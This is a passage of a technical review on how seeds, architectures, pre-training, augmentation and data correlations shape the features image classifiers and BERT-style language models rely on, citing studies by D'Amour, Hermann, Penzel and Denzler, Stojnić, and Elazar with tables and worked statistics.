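The copies of ResNet-50 have nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images, but their accuracy varies about 20 times as much on pixelated images. A smaller test set can't explain this, because the pixelated images were made from the same ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images also didn't help predict which copies would do well on distorted images. The correlations between the two were all weak, and every confidence interval included zero, although with so few copies a modest correlation could have been missed.

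The spread between copies depends heavily on the test. For ResNet-50 on ObjectNet it was only 0.2 points, though some copies were still better than others by more than random errors would explain. The copies of BiT all started from the same well-trained network, yet they varied more than the copies of ResNet-50 when the contrast was changed.

Accuracy on distorted images shows that the copies behave differently, but not which features are responsible. A copy that does badly on pixelated images may depend more on fine detail, but the test cannot confirm this. An experiment with language models came closer to measuring reliance on a particular feature. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT from scratch five times with different seeds, then trained each version on a further task with 20 more seeds, giving 100 models. One task was to score how similar two sentences are. To test for a link between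 gender and profession, they compared a sentence about a doctor walking with the same sentence about a woman and about a man. A model with no such link should score the two pairs about equally. The models' scores agreed with human judgements about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90, but D'Amour and colleagues report that reliance on gender stereotypes varied substantially with the seed in both stages of training. They also reproduced earlier findings, including those of McCoy and colleagues, that BERT models differing only in their seed behave inconsistently on tests for shortcuts in judging pairs of sentences.

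The same thing happens with medical models. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease, varying only the starting values for the last stage of training. Performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set, and the smaller number of photographs did not fully explain the difference. Two of the copies predicted probabilities about equally reliably for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability clearly differed for the new one. A similar experiment with skin conditions gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but chance was an unlikely explanation for only one of the four types tested (p = 0.03).

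Because of these spreads, one trained model cannot represent its architecture. Suppose someone trains one network of each of two architectures and finds that one is 5 percentage points more accurate on pixelated images. If both architectures vary as much as ResNet-50, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 2.4, or 3.4 points. Even if the architectures were equally accurate on average, about one comparison in seven would show a gap of 5 points or more. With ten runs of each, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 1.1 points, and a gap of 5 points would be strong evidence that the architectures differ.

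### Comparing architectures

Few comparisons of architectures include that many runs. Goyal and colleagues compared three networks on handwritten digits in which each digit had a typical colour. A parameter σ set how much the colours varied around the typical one, so a small σ meant a strong correlation between colour and digit. They recoloured the test images and measured the average absolute change in the ten class probabilities. This average can be at most 0.2, because moving all the probability from one digit to another changes two of the ten values by 1.

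For ResNet-100, the deepest of the three, the effect of colour was 0.094 when the correlation was strongest and 0.058 when it was weakest. Goyal and colleagues found that a ResNet-1 and a small network with two convolutional layers tended to respond less to colour. This agrees with the synthetic tests described earlier, in which deeper networks had a larger shortcut bias. But they give no figures for the simpler networks and don't mention repeated runs, so it is unclear how large the difference is or whether it exceeds the effect of the seed.

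Architecture seems to matter less for the preference between shape and texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested whether convolutional networks have trouble learning shape, using pictures of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. Networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed fewer examples and less time to learn the large letter. So the architecture doesn't prevent these networks from classifying by shape.

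They then trained different architectures on ImageNet and measured their shape bias on the cue-conflict images. A ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 23.2%, and replacing all its convolutions with attention, the mechanism that Transformers use, lowered this to 20.2%. Three networks modelled on the primate visual system scored 14.9%, 20.3% and 36.7%. Across 16 successful ImageNet networks trained with the same settings, the more accurate ones had a higher shape bias, but all of them followed texture more often than shape.

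This is partly because a network can encode shape without using it. A linear classifier using the output of a ResNet-50's last convolutional layer could identify the shape in 66.2% of the cue-conflict images, where guessing would give 6.25%. But only about 16% of the network's own answers matched the shape. Shape was harder to recover after the next step, in which the network averages its activations over the whole image.

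### Starting weights and the moment of stopping

Penzel and Denzler compared starting weights as well as architectures. In their CelebA experiment, they trained eight kinds of network to tell young people from old, each once from ImageNet weights and once from random weights. They measured each network's response to edits that gradually turned one young person's hair grey. They did this before training and after each of 100 epochs (passes through the data), for a total of 101 checks per network. The score in the table is the average change in output per step of the edit, and the last two columns count the checks at which greying the hair changed the prediction.

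| Network | Final accuracy, ImageNet start | Final accuracy, random start | Score, ImageNet start | Score, random start | Changed predictions, ImageNet start | Changed predictions, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvMixer | 86.1% | 81.5% | 0.0145 | 0.0114 | 32 | 49 |
| ResNet-18 | 85.4% | 84.4% | 0.0201 | 0.0038 | 55 | 10 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6% | 84.1% | 0.0115 | 0.0034 | 26 | 3 |
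| MobileNetV3-L | 85.9% | 83.1% | 0.0138 | 0.0021 | 26 | 1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 85.8% | 84.2% | 0.0319 | 0.0033 | 86 | 5 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 86.0% | 83.6% | 0.0180 | 0.0024 | 42 | 1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.5% | 72.5% | 0.0178 | 0.0085 | 54 | 55 |
| Swin-S | 85.7% | 50.3% | 0.0227 | 0.00001 | 67 | 0 |

The version with ImageNet weights had the higher score in all eight pairs, but two of these pairs are weak evidence about hair colour. The Swin network with a random start never learned the task, so its output hardly responded to anything, and the ViT with a random start was 13 points less accurate than the ViT with ImageNet weights. In each of the other six pairs, the two versions were within 5 points of each other in accuracy, and the ImageNet version's score was 1.3 to 10 times as high.

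Penzel and Denzler suggest that pre-trained networks are more accurate because they are better at exploiting correlations such as that between grey hair and age, but their experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. The two versions also received differently scaled pixel values, and the same learning rate may suit one set of starting weights better than the other. They seem to have run each version only once, and the scores all come from one photograph. On the second photograph, the starting weights made almost no difference.

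Pre-training can also reduce reliance on colour, as it did in Lim and colleagues' experiment with cats and dogs, which are among ImageNet's classes. ImageNet has no classes for age, and a network that starts from ImageNet weights may extract hair colour more easily than the subtler signs of age. If so, the effect of pre-training depends on which features it makes available for the new task.

The response to hair colour also rose and fell during training, even in late epochs. This was clearest in the DenseNet that started from ImageNet weights. It classified the unedited photograph correctly after every epoch, so the change in its response to the hair could not be seen from its accuracy on that photograph. For the ResNet-18 with ImageNet weights, greying the hair changed the prediction at 55 of the 101 checks. Someone who ran only one of those checks would have been about as likely to conclude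 that hair colour decides this prediction as that it doesn't. When to stop training is therefore another arbitrary choice that can determine the result, at least for a single photograph.

### Augmentation and the training objective

Changing the training method affected the preference for shape much more than changing the architecture did. Hermann and colleagues first studied random cropping, a standard form of augmentation (randomly altering the training images). It cuts out a random part of each image, sometimes as little as 8% of it, and enlarges that part to full size. A small crop of a dog may show fur but no outline, so cropping makes shape a less reliable guide to the label while leaving texture intact. When Hermann and colleagues always used the centre of the image instead, shape bias rose in all four networks they tried. In ResNet-50 it rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, though accuracy on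 ordinary images fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

They then added alterations that damage texture and colour more than shape. The table shows the results for ResNet-50, with each row adding one change to those above it. The last column gives accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same classes.

| Training | Shape bias | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
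|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Distorted colours | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Random noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Alterations to more of the images | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
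| Three times as many epochs | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The share of answers that matched the shape more than tripled, so shape bias did not rise merely because there were fewer texture answers. Ordinary accuracy fell by 5.5 points, as expected if texture helps on the ordinary test, for example in telling similar breeds of dog apart. The gain on sketches came almost entirely from the first few changes, while shape bias kept rising after them. A higher shape bias on the cue-conflict images therefore does not guarantee better recognition when only shape is available.

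The effect of the training objective is harder to study, because new objectives usually come with new augmentations. SimCLR, for instance, learns without labels by giving two altered versions of the same picture similar representations. Hermann and colleagues froze the layers trained with SimCLR, trained a classifier on top of them with ImageNet labels, and measured a shape bias of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50 tested the same way. The augmentations are enough to explain this gain, because a network trained on labels with SimCLR's augmentations had a shape bias of 40.4%.

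Another objective, recognising whether a picture had been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, raised ResNet-50's shape bias to 32.3%. The ratio is misleading here because answers that matched the shape rose only from 13.5% to 14.2%, while those that matched the texture fell from 48.2% to 29.8%. A third objective, which also trained the network to group altered copies of the same image, lowered the shape bias to 14.4%.

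### Changing one correlation in the data

Augmentation changes many properties of the images at once, so it shows that the data matter but not which correlation is responsible. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) changed only one correlation each time they retrained the network. They studied the traces that cameras and software leave in photographs, such as those from JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller by discarding fine detail. These traces are hard for people to see, but they correlate with what the photograph shows. In a large collection of captioned web images, for example, pictures of football tend to be taken with longer lenses than pictures of plots of land.

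To measure how much compression affects a network's recognition of objects, the researchers classify each test image twice, using the labels of the labelled images that produce the most similar activations in the network. The first time, the test image has the same compression as the labelled images of its own class, and all the other classes have a different one. The second time, it has the same compression as the other classes instead. The difference in accuracy is called the distraction, and it is zero for a network unaffected by compression.

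Stojnić and colleagues first compared networks trained on two versions of ImageNet. The larger version has a stronger association between class and compression (0.067 against 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1), and networks trained on it were more sensitive to compression. Those networks were also trained on more classes and more images, so the comparison alone does not show that the stronger association caused the greater sensitivity.

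In the retraining experiment, the researchers randomly assigned one of 22 compression settings to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They then recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. Every version of the data therefore has the same pictures and about the same mix of settings, and only the link between setting and class changes. As p rose, a ResNet-50's distraction increased, and a linear probe predicted the compression setting more accurately from its activations. At p = 0, the probe did little better than guessing. Two sizes of vision transformer showed the same general pattern, so the effect is not limited to one architecture.

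Strong correlations between compression and class lowered accuracy on the original test images but raised it on test images compressed by the same rule as the training images. The second is the i.i.d. test a developer would normally run. The networks also became better at encoding traces that nobody had linked to the classes, such as those left by resizing and by the make of the camera. Changing one correlation can therefore change how a network processes other features, apparently because the network became more sensitive to faint pixel patterns in general.

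Recompression does not help with traces from the camera itself, so Stojnić and colleagues selected three sets of 6.4 million captioned images, with associations between camera settings and topic of 0.166, 0.255 and 0.396. The type of camera interfered most with networks trained on the set with the strongest association, and tended to interfere least with those trained on the set with the weakest. This evidence is somewhat less direct, because selecting different photographs may change more than the correlation.

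DINO-family networks, which learn without labels or captions, are less sensitive to these traces. Stojnić and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which does not require predicting what a picture shows. Augmentation may again be part of the reason, since DINOv2 trains with distorted colours, blur and conversion to greyscale. Adding these three to the training of an ordinary ResNet-50 reduced its distraction from 2.7 to 1.4 points for compression, from 4.2 to 1.8 for resizing and from 3.5 to 1.6 for camera type, while its accuracy fell by less than a point.

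The effect of architecture can also depend on the training data. In Penzel and Denzler's test with coloured patches on melanoma images, all four architectures had low scores when trained without patches. When trained with patches, the vision transformer scored 0.0021, less than half the score of any of the three convolutional networks. The architectures differed noticeably only when the training data contained the correlation, so comparing models trained without patches would have missed most of the difference. However, there was only one score for each combination of architecture and training data, so the transformer's lower score could be due to chance.

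### Estimating the effect of data without retraining

Many language models are too expensive to retrain. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) tried to use existing models to estimate what retraining would show. They gave models sentences with a blank, such as "Barack Obama was born in …", and tested whether the models filled it using shallow rules. One such rule is choosing whatever appears most often with the subject in the training text, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

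For example, 269 sentences in the training text mention both Apple and the web browser Safari, and 256 mention both Google and Safari. Apple is the correct answer to "Safari is a product of …", so choosing it could reflect knowledge. Elazar and colleagues therefore also used sentences such as "Safari was sold to …". If a model chooses Apple there, the verb probably isn't affecting its choice.

The two companies differ in more than their rank, because the one mentioned most often with a subject also tends to have more mentions in absolute terms. To remove this confounding, the researchers use an adjustment formula from Pearl's theory:

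P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z)·P(Z = z), summed over z.

Here X is whether a candidate is the one most often mentioned with the subject, Y is whether the model chooses that candidate, and Z is the number of times the candidate and subject are mentioned together, grouped into five ranges. The formula compares candidates within the same range, then averages over the ranges.

Suppose there are only two ranges, and they are equally common. In the low range, a model chooses the top candidate 20% of the time and the runner-up 10% of the time. In the high range, the figures are 60% and 40%. The differences are 10 and 20 percentage points, so the adjusted effect is their average, 15 points. But if 80% of the top candidates are in the high range and 80% of the runners-up are in the low range, the model chooses top candidates 52% of the time overall and runners-up only 16% of the time. The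 unadjusted difference is 36 points, more than twice the adjusted effect.

The table gives the estimated effects for this rule and two others. The "sentence" rule is to repeat the answer from an identical sentence in the training text, and the "pattern" rule is to choose the word that most often completes the phrase, whatever the subject.

| Model | Sentence | Pattern | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
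| BERT-base | 3.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
| BERT-base, 25 runs with different seeds (standard deviation) | 3.7 (1.2) | 9.1 (1.2) | 17.8 (0.6) |
| ALBERT, four sizes | 4.2–6.3 | 3.1–8.2 | 14.0–16.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 5.4 | 16.6 | 5.8 |

The 25 runs make this one of the few comparisons that measure how much results vary by chance. RoBERTa's estimate for the subject rule is 12 points below BERT's average, or 20 times the standard deviation between seeds. The seed is therefore very unlikely to explain the gap, even though there was only one run of RoBERTa. The data cannot explain it either, because Elazar and colleagues trained their RoBERTa on the same text as BERT. They suggest that the gap may arise because BERT and ALBERT also learn to judge how two sentences fit together, and RoBERTa does not. This remains a guess until someone trains one of the models with and without that task.

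The seed mattered much less here than in D'Amour and colleagues' tests. One possible reason is that filling blanks about familiar subjects is close to what these models do in training, so the training data constrain the answer. Pixelated photographs are unlike anything in ImageNet's training set, so the data don't determine how the network responds to them. The estimates also average over many relations, which can hide differences. Across the 25 runs, the average effect of the subject rule was 57.6 points for capital cities but almost zero for occupations.

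Unlike retraining, the adjustment works only if the researchers have listed every common cause. Elazar and colleagues call this assumption strong and untestable. One cause they may have missed is how often each candidate appears in the training text as a whole. A company that is mentioned often will often appear next to Safari, and a model may also be more likely to predict its name wherever a company name fits. The subject rule would then seem to have an effect even if joint mentions had none.

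As a control, the researchers ran the same calculation on models with random weights and got effects close to zero for the subject rule. This rules out some mistakes in the method, but it cannot reveal a hidden common cause in the training text, because an untrained model has not learned from that text.

A retraining experiment would avoid the problem by changing how often Safari and Apple appear together without changing the rest of the text. This is harder than recompressing photographs, because deleting a sentence also deletes whatever else it contains. Researchers would also need to train several models with different random seeds on each version of the text, or they could mistake the effect of a seed for the effect of the data.
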